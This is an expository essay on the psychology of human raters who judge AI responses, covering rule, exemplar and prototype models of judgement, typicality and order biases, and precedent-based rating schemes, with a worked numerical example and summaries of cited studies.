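Suppose a rater judges the deposit pair with blurred text. She chooses A and says, "I checked the law in both, and B gets it wrong." The record shows that she uncovered all of A with her cursor but only the first half of B. B's only legal mistake, the seven-day rule, was in the second half.

Her explanation must be wrong. She may be confusing this pair with an earlier one, or she may assume that long chatbot answers usually contain mistakes. She could see B's length even through the blur, so it might have put her off. The record shows that the false rule didn't cause her choice, but not whether B's length did. A developer could therefore avoid treating her label as evidence that raters check legal claims.

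The record can also mislead, and the rater's report can then correct it. Suppose the record shows that she spent nine seconds on B's advice to look for old receipts, longer than on any other sentence. A researcher might conclude that the advice impressed her. When he asks what she was thinking, she says she was trying to remember whether she had kept the receipts from her last flat. She could be misremembering, but her account is at least as plausible as his guess, and he could not have learned it from the timings alone.

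When text stays blurred until a rater uncovers it, the record is better evidence of what she didn't read than of what she did. She couldn't have read a passage that stayed blurred, but she might have uncovered one without paying attention to it. An eye tracker gives weaker evidence that she skipped a passage, because the text is always visible and people can take in words slightly to the side of where the tracker places their gaze.

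A researcher should ask a rater for her reasons before showing her the record of her reading or gaze. If she sees that she spent nine seconds on one passage, she may work out an explanation as an onlooker would, and the researcher couldn't tell it from a memory. He should also be careful about having her think aloud while she reads, because a long look could just mean that she stopped reading to finish what she was saying.

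PreferRead's raters picked a reason from a menu after every choice, so its data could show how often reasons fail this test. Researchers could check how much of the two responses raters had uncovered when they picked "More Accurate". This would only catch reasons that depend on text a rater never saw. In a choice blindness experiment, a rater who had read both responses could still defend the one she had rejected by citing passages she had read.

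## Judging by rule, by remembered case and by prototype

Even a complete record of what a rater read doesn't show how she reached a judgement about two responses. Psychologists have proposed three main ways she might do it, which differ in what she needs to remember.

When a rater judges by *rule*, she looks for particular features and adds or subtracts points for each, so she only has to remember what each feature is worth. When she judges by *exemplar*, she recalls particular responses and gives the new one a score close to the scores of those it most resembles. When she judges by *prototype*, she compares the new response with her idea of a typical good response and a typical bad one. A prototype is a summary, so it may not match any response she has seen.

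All three could lead someone to reject the long answer about the deposit. One rater might have a rule to deduct half the marks for a false statement. Another might remember that an equally long answer about a gym contract turned out to be wrong. A third might feel that good chatbot answers are usually short and friendly, and that this one is neither.

### A worked example

Suppose a rater scores answers from 0 to 10 and considers three features: whether an answer is correct, whether it cites a source, and whether it is long. She remembers three earlier answers and now has to score one that is wrong, cites a source, and is long. A 1 means that an answer has the feature, and a 0 means that it doesn't.

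| | Correct | Cited | Long | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Case B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Case C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| New answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |

A rule is a weighted sum of the features:

score = starting value + sum of (weight × feature)

The rule 2 + 5 × correct + 1 × cited + 1 × long reproduces all three remembered scores and gives the new answer 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. The difference between A and C shows that a citation and length together add 2 points, but the three cases don't determine how much each adds separately. Every weighted sum that fits the three cases still gives the new answer a 4.

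Exemplar judgement starts from the distance between the new answer and each remembered one:

distance = sum of (attention weight × difference on the feature)

similarity = e^(−distance)

score = sum of (similarity × remembered score) / sum of similarities

If every attention weight is 1, the distance is the number of features on which two answers differ. The new answer differs from A on one feature, from B on two and from C on three, so the similarities are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. The score is (0.37 × 9 + 0.14 × 2 + 0.05 × 7) / (0.37 + 0.14 + 0.05), or about 7.1. The new answer scores well because it is similar to A, even though it lacks the feature that earned A most of its points.

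To judge by prototype, the rater averages the good answers, A and C, into a prototype with the features (1, 0.5, 0.5) and a score of 8. B is the only bad answer, so it is the bad prototype, with a score of 2. The new answer is at a distance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 from the good prototype and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 from the bad one. Since the distances are equal, the new answer gets a 5, halfway between their scores.

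Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, use these formulas for distance and similarity to predict how people sort items into two categories. Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Experience and Pseudo-Experience*, get a score instead of a category by averaging the values a person remembers, as in the exemplar calculation above.

### Telling the three apart

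A formula can predict a rater's scores without describing how she thinks. Suppose the rater in the example judges by exemplar but gives correctness three times as much weight as the other features. The new answer is then at a distance of 3 from A, 2 from B and 5 from C, and its score falls from 7.1 to 4.0. Anyone who saw only that score would think she had used the rule. Similarly, the regression that Movva and colleagues fitted to raters' choices is a weighted sum of features, but a good fit wouldn't show that the raters had added anything up.

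People may also combine methods. Bröder, Gräf and Kieslich (2017), in *Measuring the relative contributions of rule-based and exemplar-based processes in judgment*, tested a model that mixes the two predictions:

judgement = α × exemplar prediction + (1 − α) × rule prediction

With α at 0.4, the new answer would get 5.2, close to the prototype score of 5. The same α could describe a rater who blends both methods every time or one who switches between them.

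Psychologists therefore look for items on which the formulas clearly disagree. Olsson and Juslin asked people to judge how poisonous different kinds of a fictitious "Death Bug" were. The bugs varied in four features, such as leg length. These features added 4, 3, 2 and 1 parts per million of poison to a minimum of 50. People trained on 11 of the 16 possible bugs and then judged all 16.

The researchers had left the most and least poisonous bugs out of the training. Someone who had learned the rule could work out that the most poisonous bug had a value of 60, but someone who averaged remembered values could never go above 59, the highest value in training. For the same reason, a rater whose best remembered response scored 7 couldn't reach a 9 by averaging.

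The researchers also left three bugs of middling toxicity out of the training, then compared people's judgments of them with their judgments of three familiar bugs of the same toxicity. A rule works equally well for both sets, but a person who relies on memory should do better on the familiar bugs, because she can recall each one and its value.

Without such items, the formulas can be hard to tell apart. In *A Similarity-Based Process for Human Judgment in the Parietal Cortex*, a brain-imaging study, the exemplar formula better predicted the judgements of people in conditions meant to encourage comparison with remembered cases. In conditions meant to encourage the use of rules, the rule formula did better for some groups, but the two formulas did equally well for others.

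### When people use rules and when they use cases

People seem to prefer rules when each feature has a fixed effect, and to fall back on remembered cases when it doesn't. Peter Juslin and colleagues developed this idea in 2003 and 2008. Hoffmann, von Helversen and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it in *Tracing the path of forgetting in rule abstraction and exemplar retrieval*. People work out a feature's value by comparing two items at a time, which gives a consistent answer only if the feature always adds the same amount.

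Hoffmann and colleagues had people predict how many days fictitious butterflies would spend as pupae, based on four features such as wing colour. In one version of the task, the most important feature always added four days. In the other, the effects multiplied, so the same feature added about 1.6 days to a butterfly with none of the other features and about 6.9 days to one with all of them. A weighted sum can't capture this, but a person can still memorise individual butterflies.

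Most studies that Hoffmann and colleagues review fit this pattern, including work by Bettina von Helversen and Jörg Rieskamp. In one of their experiments, from 2009, people learned to score eight fictitious job candidates from 1 to 100 using six features, such as whether they knew C++ or Java. They went through the eight candidates 20 times with feedback, then scored 30 candidates, 22 of whom were new.

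Features of AI responses probably interact too. A citation makes a correct answer more useful but may make a false one more misleading. If so, "add a point for a citation" is a poor rule, and raters may rely more on remembered responses, though nobody seems to have tested this.

How people learn and respond also affects whether they rely on rules or remembered cases. Olsson and Juslin report that, in earlier work with the bugs, people relied more on remembered bugs when they only had to say whether a bug was dangerous, and more on rules when they had to estimate its poison. A rater might likewise rely on memory for a thumbs up or down and on rules for a score. Rosner, Brändli and von Helversen (2024), in *Eye movements as a tool to investigate exemplar retrieval in judgments*, describe research in which people relied more on remembered cases after learning about items one by one than after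 comparing pairs. Rating outputs one at a time could therefore encourage raters to rely on remembered cases more than comparing pairs does. But people in that research were learning which answers were right, and raters usually aren't told.

Rule-based judgement also declines less over time. In Hoffmann and colleagues' first experiment, people who practised in tests immediately after training, a day later and a week later stayed fairly accurate. The delay reduced their accuracy in the task with multiplying effects, but not in the one with fixed effects. In a second experiment, people who went a week without practice got worse at both tasks, and those doing the task with multiplying effects tried to reconstruct their judgements with rules, even though no simple rule worked. A rater who returns from a week's holiday may therefore judge differently even if the guideline hasn't changed.

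A person who judges by exemplar doesn't need to know which features matter or in which direction. This could make the method attractive to a new rater who can recognise a response like one she has seen but can't yet say what makes it good. However, Bröder and colleagues note that judging by exemplar is less reliable than judging by rule.

### Looking towards a remembered case

People tend to look towards the place where they first saw something when they recall it, so their eye movements can also reveal whether they are recalling a case. Scholz, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2015) used this tendency in an experiment on hiring, reported in *Eye Movements Reveal Memory Processes During Similarity- and Rule-Based Decision Making*.

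People memorised four job candidates, two invited to an interview and two rejected. Each candidate's foreign language, computer skill and previous work experience appeared in a different part of the screen. The researchers then told 27 people to follow the rule of inviting anyone with at least two of three desirable qualities. They told another 26 to invite anyone who had more in common with the invited candidates than with the rejected ones. Both groups heard descriptions of 20 candidates through headphones while looking at empty boxes where the original four candidates' details had been.

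The people who judged by similarity looked longer at a remembered candidate's box the more qualities that candidate shared with the one they were hearing about. When the two had exactly the same qualities, they looked at the matching box for about two seconds, roughly a second and a half longer than the rule group did. The rule group did not look longer at the boxes of similar candidates. Both groups followed their instructions about 95% of the time and took between nine and ten seconds per candidate, so their decisions and speed would not have revealed the difference.

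In a second study, people had to find their own method for a task that either had a simple rule or required them to remember the candidates. Again, people using similarity looked towards similar candidates, but people using a rule did not. However, in the first study neither group looked especially long at the place where the instructions had been. Looking towards a similar candidate can therefore be evidence that someone is recalling a case, but the absence of such looks is weaker evidence that they are applying a rule.

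Seitz, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments*, combined gaze data with the mixture formula. They had 48 students learn values for four geometric figures, each in its own corner of the screen, and then judge 16 figures without feedback. A figure's value depended on its features multiplicatively, which should have favoured exemplar judgement, but they used the formula to classify 32 students as mainly rule users and 16 as mainly similarity users.

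Similarity users spent 30% of the measured time looking at the empty corners, compared with 13% for rule users. For the figure with the highest value, 29, similarity users gave an average of 21.8 and rule users 25.3, as expected if averaging memories pulls judgements towards the middle. The agreement between judgements and gaze supports the classification, but the correlation between α and gaze was modest (0.25, where 1 is perfect). In a companion study where the effects added up, people looked at the corners much less.

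The gaze records also raise doubt about the exemplar formula, which averages all remembered cases. In 53% of the trials where similarity users looked at any corner, they looked at only one, usually that of the most similar figure. They may have recalled one good match and ignored the rest. In the worked example, a rater who recalled only case A would give the new answer a 9. In a model by Rebecca Albrecht and colleagues, as described by Rosner and colleagues, people then adjust the recalled score for differences they notice. If the rater took off 5 points because the new answer was wrong, her score would be 4, the same score the rule gives.

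All these tasks had correct answers. To test whether people also recall cases when they judge by personal preference, Rosner and colleagues had 40 people rate how much they would like various smoothies, while 41 others predicted a previous participant's ratings. Everyone first learned about four smoothies in different parts of the screen, then heard the ingredients of new ones. The more ingredients a new smoothie shared with the most similar learned one, the more both groups looked towards where they had learned about that one, but the effect was weaker for people rating their own preferences. Those people may have been thinking of smoothies they had drunk outside the laboratory, or reacting directly to an ingredient they disliked.

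When people looked more at the most similar smoothie, their rating was closer to its earlier rating. But when they looked most at a smoothie that shared no ingredients with the one they were rating, its earlier rating didn't predict the new one. Recalling a case therefore doesn't seem to be enough to determine a judgement, and people probably check whether it is relevant. In a second experiment, 67 people rated their own preferences, and those who weren't told to be consistent showed the same pattern as those who were.

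### From prototypes to exemplars

Prototypes have an advantage in memory because people remember the gist of a category longer than its individual members. In experiments with dot patterns, people remembered the typical pattern better over time than the particular patterns they had studied. But studies of how people sort items into categories seemed to show the opposite trend. In 1998, David Smith and John Paul Minda found that the prototype formula had a strong advantage early in learning, but the exemplar formula did better by the end.

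Earlier studies had strongly favoured exemplars, partly because researchers looked only at the final stage of learning. Exceptions help explain why people shift from prototypes to exemplars as they learn. Smith and Minda had people sort 14 nonsense words, such as "gafuzi", into two categories. Most words shared nearly all their letters with their category's prototype, but each category had one word that looked as if it belonged in the other. People who compare words with prototypes will keep getting these exceptions wrong until they memorise them.

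Devraj and colleagues suspected that the shift also depended on how often people saw each word. Smith and Minda had shown every word once in every round, which gave people an unusual amount of practice with individual items. Outside the laboratory, something a person hasn't seen for a while is usually less likely to turn up again.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 60 people who saw every word equally often throughout, and the exemplar formula's advantage again grew over time. Another 60 people saw each word often when it was new and then less and less, and the advantage shrank. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 81% as the words became rarer, while the first group's rose from 62% to 73%. In a second experiment, the exemplar formula had a larger advantage when the categories had more exceptions. With no exceptions, the two formulas predicted people's choices about equally well, so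 comparing them couldn't reveal a shift in either direction.

The results make it risky to assume that a rater will rely more on remembered cases as she gains experience. She rarely sees the same response twice, so her work is more like the condition in which words became rare. But she may remember the unusual responses, such as a rude answer that solved the user's problem. The results also don't show that experienced people always return to prototypes, since exemplars kept an advantage, though a smaller one.

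### Rules without feedback

Most raters get a written guideline and seldom learn whether their scores were right. Olsson and Juslin put people in a similar position. They paired up 40 students, with a "teacher" and a "student" in separate rooms. Both judged 11 of the Death Bugs over 220 trials, but only the teacher learned the correct value after each judgement. After every 55 trials, the teacher wrote instructions for the student, who received no other help. Pay for both depended on how well the student did in the final test.

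By the end of training, the students were about as accurate as their teachers. Like their teachers, they were less accurate on unfamiliar bugs than on familiar ones, and they gave values that were too moderate for the most and least poisonous bugs. If they had simply applied a general rule, they should have had neither problem.

Six of the 20 teachers described particular bugs, with instructions such as "Green body, short legs, long nose, no spots = 51%", which could explain why their students judged by exemplar. The rest gave general rules, for example to start at 50 and add 2 for short grey legs, but on average their students showed exemplar effects too.

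Olsson and Juslin call this *pseudo-experience*. To apply a rule, a student has to look at the bug, and she may remember it along with the value she worked out. When a similar bug comes up, she recalls that value, even though nobody told her it was correct. Her memories then act like experience, but they contain only the teacher's rule and her own use of it.

A rater could build up a similar stock of cases. Suppose she gives a padded response a 3 because the guideline penalises padding. An hour later, she sees a similar response, remembers the 3 and gives the same score without checking for padding. If asked why, she might still cite the guideline, since the first score was based on it. If she had misread the guideline the first time, she would repeat the mistake.

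The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show how often it happens to raters. Each student saw each training bug 20 times, which made the bugs much easier to remember than responses a rater sees once. The results also varied widely between students. Of two students whose teachers had mentioned no particular bugs, one judged as if by rule and the other as if by exemplar.

Alternatively, a teacher who relied on remembered bugs might have written a rule that worked best for those bugs. A student who followed that rule faithfully would also do worse on unfamiliar bugs, even without recalling any. Giving every student the exact rule for calculating the poison would test this, because any remaining advantage for familiar bugs would have to come from the student's own memory or mistakes.

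### Applying the models to ratings of AI text

No published study appears to have fitted these three models to people's ratings of AI-generated text. One obstacle is that the formulas require a list of features. In a bug experiment, the researchers choose the features, but a page-long response has too many to list, and different raters may notice different ones. The exemplar formula also requires a list of the cases a person remembers. A researcher can list the 11 bugs someone trained on, but not every explanation, email and chatbot answer a rater has read.

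An experiment could avoid some of this by giving all raters the same guideline but randomly assigning them different scored responses to study. Raters who judge purely by rule should give new responses the same scores whichever examples they studied. In the worked example, replacing case A with a short, correct, cited answer scored 8 would leave the rule's prediction for the new answer at 4, but would lower the exemplar prediction from 7.1 to 5.3 and the prototype prediction from 5 to about 4.1.

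Asking raters how they judged would also be useful. Hoffmann and colleagues cite Jeri Little and Mark McDaniel (2015), who found that people who said they had relied on memory sorted new items by similarity more often than people who said they had learned a rule. This suggests that people have some insight into which method they use, even if they can't say what caused a particular judgement. In a think-aloud session, "this is like the one about the gym" would point to a remembered case, and "wrong deadline, so that's a 2 at most" to a rule. A researcher could then check whether the raters who mention remembered cases are the ones whose scores change with the examples they studied.

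## Errors of judging by case or prototype, and the use of precedents

A rater who judges by remembered case or by prototype can misjudge a response even if her memory is perfect. She may mark it down only because its layout reminds her of a bad one. She may also accept it unchecked because it looks so much like a good answer, or rate it too highly because the last few were terrible. Psychologists have studied all three errors, though mostly with drawings, job applicants and circles rather than AI outputs. But cases can also make judgements more consistent, which is one reason courts follow precedent, and some researchers want raters to follow precedents too.

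### Irrelevant similarity

If a guideline tells raters to fail any answer that states a false rule of law, whether the answer has bullet points should make no difference. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) points out that psychologists generally assume people learn to focus on the features that matter. Under that assumption, bullet points would get an attention weight of zero in the exemplar formula.

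In 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks found that resemblance to earlier items influenced people even when they had a rule to follow. But in their materials, similar items tended to fall on the same side of the rule, so resemblance was a useful clue. In *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010) ran four experiments in which it was not. They gave people simple rules that were always right, such as "all As have a triangle", and examples to illustrate them. New items resembled the examples only in features that the rule didn't mention. The resemblance still affected which mistakes people made and how long they took.

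Hahn and colleagues compared the four experiments and concluded that people don't choose to use similarity in this way and can't consciously stop. If that's right, a rater who thinks aloud may say only that she is checking the answer for false rules, even though the layout is also affecting her judgment. Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018) likewise found conditions in which the same person used both rules and examples, with no consistent shift from one to the other as people learned more.

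The effect can be small when the rule is clear. In one experiment of this type, people got 7% of the misleading items wrong, compared with 3% of the familiar items they resembled, and the errors became rarer with practice. "All As have a triangle" is much easier to apply than "a good answer is helpful", so we can't infer from these experiments how large the effect would be for a typical rating.

In 2014, Bettina von Helversen, Stefan Herzog and Jörg Rieskamp studied a more everyday judgement. In two experiments, people used résumés to judge how suitable job applicants were. They apparently combined the résumé information by rule, but they still gave better ratings to applicants whose faces resembled those of successful former employees than to applicants who looked like unsuccessful ones.

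For AI outputs, a model's style might be the equivalent of a face. Chatbots have recognisable habits, such as praising the question or ending with an offer of further help. A rater who has just caught a wrong deadline in an answer that opened with "Great question!" may be harsher on the next answer that opens the same way. This is an inference from the experiments with drawings and faces.

Style is sometimes relevant, however. Two answers in the same style may come from the same model, and a model that got one deadline wrong may well get another wrong, so a rater's suspicion could be reasonable. She should use it to decide what to check, but not to lower the score of an answer that turns out to be correct. If she does, a developer who compares models will count the first mistake twice.

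A developer could test for this by giving raters the same correct answer in two styles, one of them the style of an earlier answer that contained a serious mistake. The raters would only have to say whether the answer states a false rule of law. Recording both their decisions and how long they take would be useful, since Hahn and colleagues found effects on both.

### Typicality mistaken for quality or truth

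Raters can also favor a response because it resembles their general idea of a good answer, rather than a particular case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term *representativeness* for this kind of thinking, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits their idea of a typical case.

In a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read a description of Tom W., a graduate student who was orderly and intelligent but had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. Another group ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The second group seems to have largely ignored how many students each field has, even though a large field is more likely when a description is vague.

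Judging by prototype can lead to a logical mistake. In their best-known example, from 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

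Psychologists have argued ever since about how much of this is an error of reasoning. Some of the students may have taken "probable" to mean "plausible", or "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. In a similar problem about men who had had heart attacks, Tversky and Kahneman found that the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked for a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage. People may make fewer such mistakes when the question is easier to picture, but they still make some.

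The seven-day rule in Response B resembles the extra detail about Linda. "The landlord loses any claim after seven days" can't be more likely than "the landlord loses any claim after some period", because the first statement implies the second. But the first sounds more like real legal advice, since laws often set exact deadlines. A rater who doesn't know the law might therefore trust B more because of the detail that makes it wrong. She might also mark down a good answer that doesn't look typical, such as a reply that just asks which country the tenant lives in.

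Both examples are guesses based on Kahneman and Tversky's work. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested directly for a bias towards typicality in judgments of AI outputs, but the outputs were images, and they found the bias in *metrics*, which are computer programs that score how well an image matches its text prompt.

The researchers built pairs of images in which the more typical image was wrong. One prompt described a pond scene with an animal and a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach and one branch. The other showed a cat, which most people would consider a more typical animal, but the branch was wrong. A metric passed only if it scored the correct image higher.

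| Who or what chose | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore, a measure of how well image and text match | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore, trained on human preferences | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |

CLIPScore and PickScore usually scored the wrong image at least as high as the right one, so their accuracy was below the 50% that tossing a coin would give.

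PickScore may not have learned this bias from the people whose preferences it was trained on. CLIPScore, which is the same kind of model but wasn't trained on preferences, did about as badly, so the bias may have been there before that training. The human raters in the study mostly chose correctly. Their other answers may not reflect typicality, because they could say that neither image matched, and it's easy to miscount branches.

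The results don't show that raters are immune to this error. The six people in this study were researchers or had postgraduate training, and they were told to choose the image that better matched the prompt. A rater asked only which image is better might well choose the cat, and it would be hard to call that a mistake. Judging text is also harder, because raters can't check a legal deadline by rereading the answer.

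A researcher could separate the effects of typicality and truth by writing four versions of the deposit answer. Two would have the usual headings, steps and exact deadlines, and two would be oddly organised. One of each pair would contain a false rule. If raters missed the false rule more often in the conventional version, typicality would be making errors harder to notice. If they simply scored both conventional versions higher, they might just find those versions easier to read.

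### The influence of recent cases

The response a rater has just seen can affect how she judges the next one. With a *contrast* effect, her judgement moves away from the previous case, so a mediocre answer looks good after a terrible one. With an *assimilation* effect, it moves towards the previous case, so the same answer looks bad because she has come to expect bad answers. Researchers have found both effects in sports judging. Assimilation seems to occur when people focus on what two performances have in common, and contrast when they focus on the differences.

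Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied order effects with a simple task. People recruited through Prolific saw circles one at a time and estimated where each ranked in size among all the circles they would see, from the smallest tenth (1) to the largest (10). They couldn't change earlier answers.

In one experiment, 50 people each saw ten circles. Half saw the five smallest and then the five largest, while the others saw the five largest twice. Both groups finished with the same five circles, which received an average score of 8.99 from the group that started with small ones and 6.78 from the group that started with large ones.

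Much of this apparent contrast effect was the correct response to the task, which was to rank each circle among all ten. For the first group, the last five circles belonged in the top half, where the correct scores average 8. For the second group, the last five were the same sizes as the first five, so the correct scores average 5.5. The gap between the groups should therefore have been 2.5 points, and it was 2.2. The experiment shows that people adjust their scale to what they have seen, which this task required but which would be a mistake for a rater who has to apply a fixed standard.

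Another of their experiments shows a clearer error. Fifty people saw five circles, first the smallest, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. The last circle was bigger than the first, but 40 people scored the two in the wrong order. Afterwards, 25 people correctly remembered that the last circle was bigger, yet 16 of them had scored the two in the wrong order. A rater could similarly give a later answer a lower score than an earlier one and then truthfully say that she thought the later one was better.

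Wang and Pananjady explain the pattern with a formula:

score = rank among the items so far / (number of items so far + 1)

Ranks start from the smallest circle. The first circle gets 1/2 whatever its size, because there is nothing to compare it with. The last circle is the second smallest of five, so it gets 2/6, or about 0.33. The formula predicts the mistake even for someone who compares every circle perfectly.

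It also suggests a correction. A score of 0.33 on the fifth item implies a rank of 0.33 × 6 = 2, so a program can put that item second from the bottom, above the first item. Wang and Pananjady's method works roughly like this, and it often recovered the true order better than the raw scores did, both in simulations and on their own data. But it only applies to people who rate items relative to one another, and it would introduce errors if a rater used a fixed standard.

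People who rate AI outputs may be in between. A scale from 1 to 5 doesn't usually say what a 3 looks like, so raters probably work this out from the responses they see. One person who used Attune said it was easy to be too harsh on the first few essays. Contrast should matter less in a pairwise comparison, because a terrible earlier pair would make both new responses look better. But a run of padded answers could still make a rater pay more attention to length, which would be criteria drift.

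*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) describes what may be a contrast effect in how people rate text. Three people scored 1,000 news and web texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), and two of them scored 250 of the texts again four months later. In an interview, one of the two said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started to look for signs of objectivity and rated the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have.

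The remark is only one rater's theory about what had influenced them, the kind of explanation that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. Both raters also changed their scores a good deal overall. On the 250 texts, most of which the researchers had chosen because people disagreed about them, the correlation between first and second scores was only 0.58 for one rater and 0.42 for the other. Order may have contributed, but so could changes of mind, or rating at home one day and somewhere else another.

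The Estonian texts appeared in random order, so researchers could use the ratings to test the theory if the survey software recorded that order. They could check whether a text got a lower score when it followed one that the *other* raters considered subjective. The rater's own previous score would be a worse guide, because a rater in the mood to give high scores may give two in a row. The same test would work on most datasets of AI ratings that record the order of the items.

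A researcher would also have to distinguish contrast from a rater's wish to vary her answers. Court judges and loan officers tend to decide the opposite way from last time, possibly because they think a run of approvals makes another one less likely. A rater who has given three 5s in a row may hesitate to give a fourth, even if she isn't comparing the responses.

### Deciding by precedent

All this might seem to be a good argument for written rules. But rules have to use words such as "helpful" and "toxic", which people interpret differently. Past decisions can show what such words mean in practice. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, therefore propose that people decide new cases from old ones, in three steps:

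1. A program finds the past cases whose text is most similar to the new case. Chen and Zhang used 15.
2. A person marks each one as a precedent, if its decision should carry over to the new case, or as a case that doesn't apply because of some important difference.
3. The most common decision among the precedents becomes the decision in the new case. If there is a tie, the precedent most similar to the new case settles it.

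Suppose a rater has to pass or fail Response B, and the program finds these five invented cases, with the most similar first:

| | Past answer (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long and accurate, about a deposit | Pass |
| 2 | Short and accurate, about a deposit | Pass |
| 3 | Long, about repairs, with a false notice period | Fail |
| 4 | Long, about a gym contract, with a false cancellation period | Fail |
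| 5 | Short, about late rent, with a false deadline | Fail |

A rater who knows that the seven-day rule is false will mark cases 3, 4 and 5, and B will fail by three votes to none. Another rater doesn't notice the false rule and marks cases 1 and 3, because both are long answers about renting. That gives one vote each way, so case 1 settles the tie and B passes. Raters can learn from the precedents how to treat a false rule, but not whether a particular rule is false.

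Chen and Zhang tested the method on social media posts, not AI outputs. They recruited 35 users of three Reddit forums to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments, and 60 people from Prolific to rate posts' toxicity from 1 to 5. Some worked from written rules and others from precedents. The correct answers were the moderators' real decisions for the first task, and the average ratings of people with similar experiences of toxic content for the second. The researchers also had an OpenAI language model do both tasks.

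| Group | Gain over written rules, people | Gain over written rules, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: has seen toxic posts but not been a target | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity: has seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| r/Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

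The gains, measured in percentage points of accuracy, are large, and people and the model show much the same pattern, which is encouraging. But the human results are less certain than they look, because the r/Coronavirus figure comes from only ten comments and none of the human results would clearly pass a strict correction for testing five groups.

The comparison also favoured precedents because the past cases came from the same moderators or groups that supplied the correct answers, so they contained information about those people's habits that the written rules lacked. That advantage is legitimate if a developer wants raters to match past decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions were better in any other sense.

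Surprisingly, merely seeing the precedents seemed to help much less. After marking the cases, people also gave their own decision, which could go against the precedents they had just marked. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from written rules. The pattern was reversed on r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and the free decisions beat the rules by 20 points. Chen and Zhang compared each kind of precedent-based decision with the rules, but not with each other, so the size of the difference between the two is uncertain. Still, developers who add a few examples to a guideline may not get the same gains.

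The precedents that raters mark can help show how they think. If one deposit rater marks only the padded answers as precedents and another marks only the answers with false deadlines, the developer can see that they rejected B for different reasons, without asking either of them for a written explanation. Chen and Zhang mention this as an advantage of recording precedents. However, a rater could choose precedents to suit a decision she has already made, just as she could make up a written reason. The free decisions also suggest that people sometimes mark a case as relevant and then don't follow it.

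### Building a collection of cases

A developer may have no past decisions to draw on for a new kind of request, unlike Reddit moderators, who have thousands. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build a collection of cases for questions to an AI model, using legal advice as an example.

The researchers started with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice. One came from the owner of a mobile game company who wanted a legal strategy. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which type of response would be appropriate, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, and what their choice depended on. For the game company, it depended partly on where the company operated, whether any users were children, and what its advertisers did with data.

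A language model then rewrote each question to vary one of these dimensions at a time. In one version of the game question, the advertisers collected no data. In another they collected it separately, and in a third they also shared it with the company. Members of the public would then rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of response was, and correct any rewritten questions that made no sense. The paper proposes and illustrates this process but doesn't test whether the resulting cases improve judgements.

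For the deposit question, an expert would probably say the answer depends on where the tenant lives, so the collection could include the same question from several countries. But ratings of response types would only show whether people want a specific answer at all. To help with Response B, the collection would also need particular answers, including some that state a false deadline.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares such collections with the way judges reason. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and different in endless ways, so a collection of cases doesn't determine the next decision until someone decides which similarities matter. Written principles have the opposite weakness, since a word like "fairness" gives little guidance until people apply it to particular cases. Caputo suggests using each to make up for the other's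 weakness. People would choose a principle, a language model would write borderline cases, and people would say whether the principle applied to each one and why.

He also objects to letting experts choose the dimensions, because this limits the collection to differences the experts already consider important and leaves out other groups' views. He would have a language model vary the cases more freely and let the important differences emerge from people's decisions. That could work well for questions of value, such as how blunt an answer should be. It seems riskier for legal questions, where members of the public may not realise that a deadline depends on the country. Caputo presents an argument rather than an experiment, and says that only experiments can show which approach works. He has begun working with the team that proposed the repositories.

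Sunstein values cases partly because people can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons, which he calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. The two deposit raters reached this kind of agreement, and it is enough to settle the deposit question. But once "A is better than B" becomes a precedent, it matters whether A was preferred for being short or for being accurate, because the next pair may contain a short false answer and a long true one. Judges publish their reasons to address this problem. Chen and Zhang left out that step to save effort, and asked only whether a past case applied.

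### Which errors precedents could reduce or introduce

None of the work on precedents measured their effect on the three errors, so what follows is inference. Chosen precedents seem most likely to reduce the influence of recent cases. A rater who has just read ten terrible answers would see the same precedents as one who has just read ten good ones, which should give them a more similar idea of what deserves a pass. Wang and Pananjady say that occasional calibration essays, with feedback to graders who drift, are effective in large essay-marking programmes. But the precedents also become recent cases. If 12 of the 15 on the screen are failures, the new response may look good by contrast.

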